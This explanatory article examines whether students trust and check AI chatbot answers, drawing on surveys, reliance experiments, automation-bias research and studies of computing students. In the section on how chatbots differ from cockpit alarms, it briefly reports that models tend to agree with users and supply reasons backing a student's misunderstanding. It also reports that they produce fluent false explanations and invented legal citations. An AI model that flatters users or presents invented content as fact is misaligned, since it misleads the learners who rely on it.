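# Students' trust in AI answers, the need to check them, and whether that keeps cognitive skills important

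## What is the argument that checking AI keeps cognitive skills important?

Cognitive skills are mental abilities such as critical thinking, problem solving, working memory and information literacy (the ability to find, evaluate and use information). Universities have long treated them as a central aim of education. Chatbots built on large language models, which write text in reply to typed questions, can do much of the work that used to exercise these skills, so students and teachers now ask which of them will still matter. One common answer is that people will still need the skills to judge whether the AI is right.

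A student a few weeks into a programming course might have to work out what a short block of Python code prints. A chatbot gives an answer and a clear, confident explanation of how the loop produces it. The student could not have written that explanation and has no obvious way to fault it. They can accept the answer, reject it, or spend ten minutes tracing the loop by hand. In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026) put 432 undergraduates in roughly this position. Each student worked through fourteen Python problems, each with a scripted chatbot recommendation and its reasons. Eight recommendations were sound, and six contained a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis.

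Rani, Cenko and Cruz Castro (2026) argue in *Perceived Importance of Cognitive Skills Among Computing Students* that cognitive skills will probably remain important, perhaps more than before, because people who work with AI must be able to assess its output. They offer this argument to explain why their survey results are concerning, but do not test it. In *Cognitive Skills in the Age of AI* (Rani, Le and colleagues, 2026), a few of the computing students interviewed gave the same reason for why cognitive skills still matter.

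### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. AI answers are sometimes wrong.
2. The person who uses a wrong answer bears the consequences.
3. Telling a right answer from a wrong one takes skill.
4. So the skill stays important for anyone who uses AI.

It is easy to show that AI answers are sometimes wrong. How strongly this supports checking them depends on how often the AI is wrong on the questions students actually ask, and whether students could catch the errors. Strong current models are right most of the time, so the claim can remain true but become a weaker reason to check. It would stop being a practical reason once users who overrule the AI are usually wrong.

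Court cases are the clearest evidence that users bear the consequences of AI errors. *AI Hallucination Cases*, lawyer Damien Charlotin's database of court filings with AI-invented content, lists *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers used ChatGPT for research, filed fabricated precedents and were fined $5,000. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, a law firm in Illinois and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations. A student's losses, such as a lost mark or a misconception carried into the next course, are usually smaller and slower to appear. Evidence against this step of the argument would come from settings where errors do almost no harm, or where a teacher, an employer or the AI's maker is held responsible for them.

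The argument depends mostly on the claim that judging answers takes skill. That claim would gain support if people with more of the skill accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones more often than people with less. The best evidence would be an experiment that raised the skill in one group but not in another. The claim would lose support if skilled people did no better, or if unskilled people could do just as well with a simple routine like running the code or looking up the citation. The lawyers in *Mata* are an awkward example for the argument. They had years of legal training, and exposing an invented case takes little more than a search for it, so they seem to have lacked the habit of checking rather than the ability.

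Even if all of that holds, the conclusion also depends on two assumptions that people rarely state. The first is that users who have the skill will use it. The second is that nothing else, such as a second AI system or a program that tests the answer, does the checking better or more cheaply. If either assumption is false, having the skill may make little difference to what happens.

### General thinking or knowledge of the subject?

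The word "skill" can also mean either general critical thinking or domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the subject the answer is about, and the argument leads to a different conclusion depending on which is meant. Rani, Cenko and Cruz Castro defined critical thinking for their participants as "the ability to evaluate information objectively and make reasoned judgments", which doesn't mention any particular subject. In the Python loop example, a careful and sceptical student who does not know that `range(5)` stops at four may find the flawed explanation as reasonable as a sound one, while a student who does know may see the error at a glance without being especially reflective.

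The two readings call for different teaching. If checking answers depends on general thinking skills, a good course in critical thinking should help students check answers on any topic. If it depends on domain knowledge, students need to learn more Python to check Python answers and more physics to check physics answers, and nobody can learn enough to check everything a chatbot will answer.

Correlations from experiments with students do not yet separate the role of domain knowledge from that of general thinking skill. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) links good handling of AI programming advice to programming literacy (r = .370) and to need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking (r = .371). In the larger experiment by Pitts and colleagues, both correlations were near zero (−.04 for programming literacy and .04 for need for cognition). The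 result for programming literacy is weaker evidence against the importance of domain knowledge than it looks, because the researchers asked students how well they understood programming instead of testing them. Need for cognition likewise does not directly measure thinking skill, since someone can enjoy thinking without being good at it.

A third possibility is that knowledge mainly changes which mistakes people make. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. The teams' own skill at answering did not predict how well they used the AI. Some strong teams ignored good advice, some weak teams accepted bad advice, and teams of middling skill best balanced the two risks.

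### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

People use "trusting AI" to mean both an attitude and a behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later research still builds on, separates the two. Trust is the attitude of expecting the AI's answer to be right or helpful, while reliance is the behaviour of using the answer, whatever the person thinks of it. A student may doubt a chatbot and still paste in its answer an hour before the deadline. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show whether students catch errors.

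For that, researchers compare what the user did with whether the AI was right, which gives four outcomes:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

As rates, over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects. Appropriate reliance is the share of all answers, right and wrong together, that the user treats correctly. If *p* is the share of AI answers that are right, *o* the over-reliance rate and *u* the under-reliance rate, then

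appropriate reliance = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

A user who accepts everything has *u* = 0 and *o* = 1, so scores *p*. Selective acceptance scores higher only when (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) is greater than *pu*, that is, when the errors caught outnumber the right answers rejected. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time and a user catches 40 percent of its errors, that user scores below *p* if they also reject more than about 13 percent of the right answers.

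In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI advice was right 75 percent of the time, but appropriate reliance was only 61.8 percent when people saw the plain advice and 66.9 percent when they saw the most detailed version. In both conditions, people would have done better by accepting all the advice. The extra detail raised the score without making people any better at telling good advice from bad. Under-reliance was also the more common error in *AI, Take the Wheel*, where teams missed 3.9 percent of their chances to gain from the AI and let it mislead them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right. Those two percentages have different bases, but they suggest that rejecting AI advice is not always a sign of good judgement.

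Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an answer and how likely it is to be right. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They separately define resolution as how finely trust follows differences in capability. A student who believes that a chatbot is right nine times in ten may be correct about its average accuracy and still not know which answers are wrong. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) want schools to make calibrated trust an explicit goal, arguing that learners need a working understanding of where a system fails before they can know when to doubt it.

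A serious objection to judging people by outcomes alone is that a person can accept a wrong answer and still have decided well, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Suppose the AI is right nine times in ten, the student's own guess is right five times in ten, and nothing visible separates the good answers from the bad. The sensible policy is to accept every answer, but a student who does so has an over-reliance rate of 100 percent by the table.

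Guo and colleagues instead define a person's level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They count this as over-reliance only when it exceeds the level of an ideally rational person with the same information. A person can also follow the AI at the right overall rate but on the wrong occasions, and the framework measures that loss separately. The argument about skills depends on this second failing, because accepting an AI's error shows a lack of skill only if a more skilled person could have noticed something wrong. Counting outcomes is easier, though, and 13 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report over-reliance as agreement with wrong advice.

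### Cockpits and the origin of automation bias

Concern about people accepting a machine's errors predates chatbots. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people work with automated aids in aircraft. They used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgement. They distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it.

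*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of those recommendations.

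Too much trust in the aid does not fully explain this. Students estimated that it was about 82 percent reliable, when it was actually 94 percent reliable, so they trusted it too little and still made errors by following it. The aid did help overall, as the group that used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the group without it.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse," and they traced much disuse to false alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people left to supervise it. Lee and See later gave examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that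 could have helped them.

This older research casts doubt on the assumption that people who can check will check. Skitka's students could have checked just by glancing at a gauge. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, reports that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests that the user's attitude is at fault and that training is the natural cure, when some of the causes lie elsewhere.

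### How a chatbot differs from a cockpit alarm

A chatbot will answer questions about Python, tax law or a rash, whereas a cockpit alarm has a narrow job and the pilot can check it against other instruments. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this range can make a model seem competent at everything and hide the areas where it is weak. A chatbot's answers can also be partly right, which makes them hard to classify as simply right or wrong. Omissions are even harder to classify, since a student can accept every sentence of an answer and never learn of the exception it left out.

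Unlike a buzzer, a chatbot also gives reasons. Raees and Papangelis note that experiments have often found that explanations increase over-reliance, although in principle they should help because a student can trace the reasoning. False explanations are as fluent as true ones, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake polish for reliability. They also describe models' tendency to agree with the user, so a student who asks a leading question may get reasons that support their own misunderstanding.

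Skitka's participants had a gauge they knew was accurate. The student with the Python loop can run the code, if the assignment allows it. A student checking a historical interpretation or a step in a proof may have no such tool, and then has to compare the chatbot's reasons with what they already know about the subject.

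## What do students say about the skills they will need once AI is common?

The most direct evidence on whether students expect to need this kind of judgement comes from 17 computing students at the University of Florida, who appear in two 2026 papers by Rani and colleagues. For the April paper, the researchers met each student alone on a video call for about half an hour. They defined eleven cognitive skills, and the student rated how important each one is for computing professionals, from 1 (not important at all) to 10 (very important). The student then rated the skills again for 2015, before tools like ChatGPT existed, and for an imagined future with more AI. The September paper adds four computer science instructors and interviews about why people's ratings changed.

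The table shows the average ratings. The *p* value, available only for students, is the chance of seeing differences at least this large between the three periods if students' views had stayed the same.

| Skill | Students, 2015 | Students, now | Students, future | *p* | Instructors, 2015 | Instructors, future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 9.52 | 9.29 | 6.52 | <.001 | 9.75 | 8.25 |
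| Critical thinking | 9.29 | 9.11 | 8.35 | .07 | 9.50 | 10.00 |
| Abstract reasoning | 9.11 | 9.23 | 6.47 | <.001 | 9.00 | 8.00 |
| Systems thinking (how parts of a system interact) | 9.05 | 9.00 | 7.76 | .01 | 9.50 | 7.00 |
| Information literacy | 8.82 | 8.70 | 7.29 | .03 | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| Creativity | 8.23 | 7.11 | 8.29 | .10 | 7.75 | 6.00 |
| Decision making | 8.17 | 8.05 | 8.00 | .92 | 8.25 | 9.50 |
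| Attention control | 8.05 | 7.41 | 7.17 | .26 | 7.25 | 6.50 |
| Working memory (holding information briefly) | 8.00 | 6.47 | 5.47 | <.001 | 8.75 | 4.50 |
| Cognitive flexibility (switching between tasks) | 7.81 | 7.11 | 6.35 | .01 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) | 7.58 | 7.00 | 8.05 | .04 | 6.75 | 6.50 |

In Rani and colleagues' April paper, the table shows that students expect nine of the eleven skills to become less important, while the ratings for metacognition and creativity rise slightly. The abstract says all eleven decline, and the discussion says ten. The September paper wrongly concludes that working memory falls the most for students. Problem solving falls by 3.00 points and working memory by 2.53, though working memory ends with the lowest rating.

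Students also disagreed widely about the future, which the averages don't show. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings spread around the average, is 0.71 for problem solving in 2015 and 2.47 for the same skill in the future. For abstract reasoning in the future, it is 2.96 on a scale that spans only nine points. Some students probably still rated these skills near ten while others rated them below five, so an average of about 6.5 may not be close to many students' ratings.

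Critical thinking holds up better than most skills, and it ends as the students' top-rated skill for the future. Its average rating still drops by almost a full point. Rani and colleagues find it reassuring that this decline is not statistically significant, but *p* = .07 from 17 people is weak evidence that nothing changed, because a study this small could easily miss a real decline of that size.

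The results for the seven skills that pass the usual threshold of .05 carry the opposite risk, that some passed by chance. Rani and colleagues ran eleven tests and report no correction for multiple testing. If students' views had not changed and the tests were independent, there would be about a 43 percent chance of at least one test passing. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and then only problem solving, working memory and abstract reasoning still pass. The fall in information literacy is among the four results that no longer pass.

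### Why would information literacy fall?

The fall in students' average rating for information literacy, from 8.82 to 7.29, matters more for the argument about checking than any other number in the table. Nearly all of the drop comes between now and the future, while the instructors keep their rating at 9.75. The definition that participants received includes evaluating information, so judging a chatbot's answer counts as information literacy at least as clearly as it counts as critical thinking. If students expected to spend their careers checking AI output, this should be one of the last skills they rate lower.

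The drop may have occurred because students took "information literacy" to mean finding information, which they expect AI to do for them. Rani and colleagues give this explanation, and four students said in interviews that AI can now give people information. These students might still think that evaluation matters but have counted it under critical thinking. It isn't possible to tell from the ratings, because each skill combines several activities and no item covered only judging AI answers.

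Rani and colleagues offer a bleaker explanation for the fall in systems thinking. They suggest that AI may become an "unquestioned companion" whose inner workings professionals no longer care about. Students who expected that would hardly expect to check its answers. The researchers are speculating, though, and students did not tell them this.

The list of skills also leaves out knowledge of programming, so the survey doesn't measure whether students expect to need that knowledge to check code. It may be the more important kind of skill. Participants in the discussions behind *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) thought that fundamentals such as algorithms, debugging and operating systems had become more essential for understanding and applying code that AI writes.

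The instructors' ratings fit the checking argument better than the students' do. The instructors' ratings for critical thinking and decision making rise, those for information literacy hold steady, and those for working memory fall by almost half. But the gap between students and instructors on information literacy is suggestive at best. There were only four instructors, so a four-point change in one person's rating would move the average by a whole point. Rani and colleagues also list a statistical test comparing the two groups among their methods, but do not report its result.

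### How many students mentioned checking?

The interviews come closer to the question. Researchers split each answer into separate reasons and sorted the reasons into categories. These are the counts for why the importance of skills would change in the future:

| Reason | Students (of 17) | Instructors (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do better | 6 | 2 |
| AI needs human assistance | 6 | 3 |
| Humans are creative, AI is not | 5 | 0 |
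| Skills remain important | 3 | 0 |
| To assess AI's response | 2 | 0 |
| AI can be wrong | 2 | 0 |

Only two students explicitly mentioned assessing what the AI produces. A looser count that includes the two who said AI can be wrong and the six who said it will need human help comes to ten, or fewer if some students gave more than one of these reasons. It is unclear whether the six belong in this count, because "help" could mean checking the AI's work, giving it instructions or finishing what it leaves undone.

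Rani and colleagues present these as reasons for a change in importance, so the counts alone do not show whether a student thought that assessing AI would make a skill more or less important. In the text of the September paper, some participants argued that the decline in skills like working memory and problem solving would be limited because people must still work with AI and evaluate its outputs. Rani and colleagues go further, claiming that cognitive skills may matter even more than before.

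When the researchers asked how people should prepare, eight students and three instructors recommended training in how to use AI effectively. Six students suggested working on one's own skills, and five students and one instructor suggested attempting a problem alone before turning to AI. None of these categories is specifically about learning to check AI answers, although good training in using AI could include that.

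The counts are uncertain. In the first round, the two people coding the interviews agreed only 57.1 percent of the time overall, and 52 percent of the time on the reasons for change. They discussed the answers they had both coded, coded everything again and reached 85.7 percent. This method is reasonable, but a category with two students can grow or shrink by half if the coders move a single answer. Rani and colleagues also write in the September paper that "8 of 14" participants expected skills such as working memory to matter less because AI outperforms humans. The eight matches the six students and two instructors in the table, but they do not explain where the 14 comes from when they interviewed 21 people.

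The two papers almost certainly describe the same students, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Both describe a group of ten men and seven women, with nine Asian students, seven White students and one African American student. All 33 average ratings also match to within a hundredth of a point.

The students also had to guess about two of the three periods. They were about 20 years old on average, so they were children in 2015, and their ratings for that year reflect what they imagine programming was like. For the future, they were told only that AI would be more integrated, not how often it would be wrong. Students who pictured an assistant that regularly makes mistakes could reasonably rate critical thinking very differently from students who pictured one that almost never does, which might account for some of the spread.

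### What larger groups of students expect

Some Dutch students said much more plainly that the need to check AI answers keeps cognitive skills important. In early 2025, two lecturers at Fontys, a university of applied sciences, gave an AI coding tool to four groups of students in the Netherlands and South Africa and collected 107 written reflections. Van Bokhorst and Suilen (2026), in *Vibe coding before the trend*, quote one student who thought critical thinking and problem solving now mattered more, because "you have to be able to properly assess whether the suggestions are correct." The Florida students, by contrast, expected problem solving to lose more importance than any other skill.

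The lecturers noticed this shift from memorising to evaluating most strongly among 54 students in computing-related programmes and least among seven journalism students. They do not say how many students expressed it, and they acknowledge that they did not design the sessions as a study. The computing students had also spent their second day reviewing and improving another team's code, which may have made them more likely to write that evaluation matters.

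Much larger surveys exist, but they mostly ask about the ability to use AI. The shares who expect to need it vary a lot with the wording and the group:

- Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, found that 68 percent of 1,054 UK undergraduates thought it essential to understand and use generative AI effectively "to thrive in today's world".
- In the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), which gathered responses from 27,284 students, 45 percent expected AI skills to be essential in their field by the time they graduate.
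- In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29, 48 percent of those still at school thought they would need to know how to use AI in their future job.

Students' expectations also vary by field and region. Among science and engineering students, the Digital Education Council found that 59 percent in the Asia-Pacific region expected AI skills to be essential, compared with 37 percent in the United States and Canada. The Florida students belong to the more sceptical group by background, though they may not share its views.

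This is consistent with the Florida ratings, because a student can believe AI skills are essential and be either optimistic or pessimistic about the future of critical thinking. "AI skills" might also include checking AI answers. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend that universities teach critical evaluation as part of AI literacy, but the statement they put to students mentions only understanding and using the technology.

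Many students worry that AI will weaken their thinking. Two-thirds of the students in the Digital Education Council's survey feared that AI could make learning too shallow and discourage critical thinking and creativity. In Gallup's survey, 42 percent expected AI to hurt their ability to think carefully about information. People rarely worry about losing something they consider useless, so these answers suggest that many students still value critical thinking. They might value it for checking AI, for exams, for jobs or for its own sake, but neither survey covered their reasons.

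A few surveys asked people to choose between skills. In Oxford Scholastica's *Parents and Students on the Skills That Will Matter Most* (2026), critical thinking came first with roughly 23 percent. The company, which sells courses to teenagers, surveyed just over 400 people and combined parents with students, so the result may mainly reflect parents' views. More relevantly, for a 2024 report, the consultancy EY asked young people which skills someone needs to use AI well. Critical thinking was among the top answers, together with creativity and curiosity, coding, and writing. This is consistent with the idea that using AI well includes judging its answers, but respondents might equally have valued critical thinking because it helps people ask better questions.

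Cambridge's *Preparing learners to thrive in a changing world* surveyed teachers and school students about what schools should prepare young people for. Students favoured thinking skills such as problem solving, decision making and critical thinking less strongly than teachers did, and were more likely to give top priority to being ready for a career or getting into university. The questions were not about AI, so the results suggest that a gap between teachers and students over thinking skills need not come from different beliefs about AI.

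### Employers and educators put checking near the top

Employers seem less willing than the Florida students to dismiss human skills. *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most* (Marken and Malek Ash, 2026) reports that two-thirds of US employers say AI has changed what they look for in entry-level workers. But the main finding in NPR's coverage of the same poll, *Job hunting?* (2026), was that the 2,500 people surveyed, who all make hiring decisions, value communication and critical thinking in new hires over the ability to use AI tools. These employers were describing what they want now, while the Florida students were imagining a later period, so both groups could be right.

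The surveys in *Four Years of GenAI* (2026) included an item that the Florida study lacked, "critical evaluation of AI-generated output." Ninety-three percent of the computing educators and all of the hiring professionals rated it very or extremely important. It is hard to disagree with an item worded like that, so students might well have rated it just as highly if asked.

The hiring professionals were less impressed by what graduates can do. Of these professionals, 67 percent saw a large gap in graduates' code review skills, 61 percent in debugging and 59 percent in evaluating AI output. All three skills are forms of checking, and the two cited most often require knowing how to program.

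## Do students who say they check AI answers really check them?

Most students say they check AI answers at least some of the time. The share who say so depends heavily on the question asked, and there is very little evidence on whether students do what they say.

In April 2026, the Policy Institute at King's College London asked 899 British university students who use AI how often they "check or verify the output before using it", for example by looking up original sources (*AI and the Future of Work*, 2026). Forty-three percent said they always (15 percent) or usually (28 percent) do, while 37 percent said sometimes, 15 percent rarely and 4 percent never.

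Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, got a figure more than twice as high. Of the 313 students they surveyed in China in July and August 2026, 91.6 percent agreed or strongly agreed with an item on verifying AI output. The questions differ enough to explain much of the gap, though these students may also be more careful than the British ones. Fan and Liu asked how strongly students agreed with a statement, while the Policy Institute asked how often they checked. A student who checks only important answers could agree with Fan and Liu's item and choose "sometimes" on the Policy Institute's. The British figure rises to 80 percent if it includes everyone who checks at least sometimes. Fan and Liu's item also belonged to a set on responsible use, along with one on academic integrity, so students could easily guess which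 answer sounded better.

### Why the trust figures differ

Surveys of trust disagree just as much. Shibani and Lim summarise an Australian survey of more than 8,000 students. The researchers designed it after holding 20 focus groups, according to Buckingham Shum and Girdler (2024). *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a UK survey modelled on the Australian one. In *Trust in Information Generated by KU GenAI Platform among Undergraduate Students*, Gohwong, Satananchai and colleagues (2026) asked students at Kasetsart University in Thailand about the university's own AI system. Stephenson and Armstrong asked UK students what puts them off using AI, but report no direct question on trust or checking.

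| Survey | Students and date | Topic of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shibani and Lim | Over 8,000 in Australia, 2024 | Trust in AI | 27% trust it |
| | | Changing what AI produces | 65% always or almost always do |
| Times Higher Education | Over 6,000 at seven UK universities, reported July 2026 | Accuracy of AI output | 51% of users feel negative about it |
| Gohwong and colleagues | 530 at one Thai university, January–February 2026 | Trust in the university's system | 4.33 out of 5 |
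| Stephenson and Armstrong | 1,054 UK undergraduates, December 2025 | Reasons to use AI less | 35% name false results |
| Policy Institute at King's College London | 899 British AI users, April 2026 | How often they check output | 43% usually or always |
| Fan and Liu | 313 in China, July–August 2026 | Agreement with an item on verifying | 91.6% agree |

The Thai students seem to trust AI far more than the Australians do. One reason could be that they were rating a system their university had vetted. The platform still gives students access to commercial models such as GPT and Gemini, but the university adds oversight, data protection and a research tool that lists its references. Gohwong and colleagues had also surveyed students at the same university about commercial chatbots in 2025, and those students reported high trust overall but rated accuracy as only moderate. For the university's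 own platform, accuracy scored 4.25 out of 5. The university's backing may have raised that rating, but a year of improvements in the models may have raised it too.

A bigger problem is that Gohwong and colleagues count checking as part of trust. Their trust score combines accuracy, usefulness and "response verification", which has the highest average of the three, at 4.42. They wanted to capture a critical kind of trust, in which people evaluate information before they use it. But a student who checks everything because they doubt the system can raise the score. The score therefore can't be compared with the Australian 27 percent, which comes from students saying they trust AI.

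The Australian figure on changing the output has a similar weakness as evidence of checking. The 65 percent said they change what AI produces "to suit their needs", which could mean shortening it or making it sound less like a chatbot. A student can reword every sentence of a wrong answer and keep the error. Shibani and Lim infer that the 10 percent who never change anything paste AI output straight into their work. They may well be right, but a student who has confirmed that an answer is correct also has no reason to change it.

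People can also distrust AI in general but trust a particular answer. They tend to ask a chatbot questions they expect it to handle, so they probably trust its answers to those questions more than they trust AI overall. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study, found high trust in AI output among participants who had chosen to use it. These participants felt less able to prove a solution correct as the problems got harder.

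Students may be worrying less about errors. In Stephenson and Armstrong's previous survey, 51 percent of students said that false results made them less likely to use AI, but only 35 percent said so in the latest one. The share who feared being accused of cheating also fell, from 53 to 42 percent, so some of the change may reflect growing comfort with AI in general. The Australian survey dates from 2024, so its figure of 27 percent may be too low for students today.

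### What students count as checking

Students call many different things "checking," and some can reveal much more than others. Fan and Liu also interviewed 18 students. One had received invented references and now asks for a link to each paper and opens it to see whether the paper exists. Another found mistakes in calculations and counts and now redoes them by hand. Others go back to the original source or run the code. Two compare answers from different AI tools, and one of them counts agreement as a check, although two tools can make the same mistake.

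Engineering students have a further set of methods. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) sorts their descriptions into categories, which include:

- solving the problem again independently
- reading through the AI's steps to look for errors
- solving the problem first and then asking the AI to check the result
- asking a professor or teaching assistant
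- checking only when an answer seems off or surprising

In the third method, the AI checks the student rather than the reverse. This gives the student an independent answer to compare, but if the two answers disagree, the student still has to work out which one is wrong. Checking only surprising answers takes little effort and catches absurd errors, but it will miss any error that looks plausible.

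Some students check an AI's answer by questioning the same AI again. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) analysed students' comments on how they identify hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI presents as fact. Forty-six percent of the comments mentioned some form of verification. Of those, 70 percent described comparing the answer with something outside the model, such as lecture slides, a textbook or the result of running the code. The other 30 percent described going back to the same model, for example to repeat the question and see whether the answer changed, or to ask how confident it was. About a third of all comments therefore mentioned a check against something outside the model.

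Students' answers also depend on whether researchers give them a list of checking methods. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), computing students ticked the methods they had used on particular assignments. Between 93 and 100 percent of those who used AI ticked at least one, and about half ticked exactly two. One option was "manual reasoning," which could cover anything from tracing a program line by line to reading an answer and deciding that it makes sense.

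Ibitoye and Popoola (2026), in *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models*, did not settle whether students who say they check AI answers really do. Between February and April 2026, they asked 225 students, mostly in computing, which strategy worked best for getting useful results from AI. Only 16 of the 111 strategies students mentioned were verification, while 46 were about giving the AI more context. Checking was not the first thing most of them thought of, but the question was about useful results, so many students who check may have had no reason to mention it.

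Even those 16 mentions may not all be about checking the AI. Ibitoye and Popoola describe the category in their text as comparing AI output with answer keys, outside sources or the student's own reasoning, but in their table as using the AI to confirm that something is correct. The table's example is a student who uses the AI to check answers when there is no answer key. That student relies on the AI to judge their work, which is nearly the opposite of checking the AI.

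### The student who accepted a wrong answer on tax law

One of Fan and Liu's interviewees asked an AI about a tax law topic that was new to them and at first accepted an inaccurate answer. The student concluded that judging AI output depends on understanding the subject.

The tax-law example is one student's recollection, and it doesn't show that knowing more tax law would have exposed the error. Looking up the rule in an official source might have been enough. Another student in the same interviews, asked about evaluating AI answers, said "my judgment is not yet that strong", but looks up data and citations in authoritative sources. Looking things up can make up for a lack of expertise when checking a citation or a statistic. It helps less when the student must first know which rule applies, or must interpret what the source says.

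Fan and Liu's survey suggests that many students notice this limit. When asked how their skills had changed since they began using AI, 89.1 percent said they had become more efficient, while 74.4 percent said they had become better at judging whether its output is accurate. More students say they verify answers than say they have become better at judging accuracy, so some presumably check without much confidence in the result.

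### Why students use AI that they do not trust

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, January 2026) offers a reason why so many students rely on AI tools whose accuracy they doubt. The paper is based on interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. Each student compared pairs of explanations on electrical engineering, one written by a person and one by an AI. Some explanations were deliberately wrong. The students first saw the pairs without author labels, and later with labels that were either correct or swapped.

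The students trusted teaching staff more than AI, because staff know the subject and where learners struggle. But they often avoided asking staff for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They used AI heavily because it is private and always available, even though they thought it was error-prone. One called it "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning. Another knew it makes mistakes and admitted to using it "way more than I probably should."

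Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on social factors such as privacy and access. Their evidence is what eight students from one field said in interviews, which is too small a sample to show that this is generally true, and they don't count which explanations the students chose. But other students describe the same attraction. One of Fan and Liu's interviewees found it less embarrassing to ask an AI than a teacher, and a student in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey liked being able to ask questions "without judgement" as often as needed. According to Student Voice, a company that publishes summaries of education research, a much larger study with 6,960 respondents at four Australian universities found that students use AI for feedback but trust teachers more.

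The students Pal and colleagues interviewed were mainly explaining whom they turn to for help, not whether they use the answers. A student can ask a chatbot twenty questions in an evening and discard half the replies. If students check the answers they keep, frequent use with low trust may therefore be harmless, or even sensible, since unreliable help can be better than none when nobody else is awake.

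Much of what students ask AI for also can't be factually wrong. *What your students are actually doing with GenAI* (2026), an article in Times Higher Education by three lecturers at the University of Westminster, reports on a survey of 441 students there. They mostly used AI to find ideas, clarify concepts, plan assignments, edit and summarise. They were happiest with it for language tasks such as grammar and structure, and much less satisfied with it for research. A student who distrusts a chatbot's facts can still reasonably ask it for a better opening sentence. Using it to clarify concepts or summarise readings is riskier, because the student can come to believe its errors.

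### Checking is selective

Students who know a lot about AI do not check everything either. *From AI literacy to cognitive AI safety* (2026), a study listed by Flinders University in Australia, includes interviews with 12 highly AI-literate participants. They checked selectively, depending on the stakes, their familiarity with the subject, the effort required and whether they would be personally accountable. In the study's survey of 311 university students, those with more AI literacy scored higher on a scale of safe AI use, but literacy explained only a modest part of the differences in scores.

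It is reasonable for students to check some answers and not others. They don't need to verify every suggestion for a title, and it makes sense to check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. How hard an answer is to check is a worse guide, because answers that are hard to check are no more likely to be right. Students might check familiar topics more because the errors are easier to find, or less because they feel confident. Only checking them less would leave time for the subjects in which they most need help.

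In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), students reported checking AI output less in teams than alone, and accountability may explain the difference. On individual assignments, an average of 69.9 percent used manual reasoning, 54.6 percent ran tests, 28.1 percent searched the web or documentation, and 12.2 percent did not verify the output. "No verification" made up 7.4 percent of the answers for individual assignments and 32.6 percent for team assignments. These two figures appear to be shares of all the boxes ticked, which would explain why 7.4 percent is lower than 12.2 percent. If so, at least 32.6 percent of students skipped checking in teams.

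Running tests fell most, from 33.2 to 13.8 percent on the same basis, while manual reasoning barely changed. Perhaps each member assumed that someone else would test the code. What the teams had to produce may also matter, especially on the first team assignment, where 61.4 percent reported no verification. Answers about checking can vary widely within the same course, so asking students whether they are "someone who checks" will miss much of that variation.

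### How far can these reports be believed?

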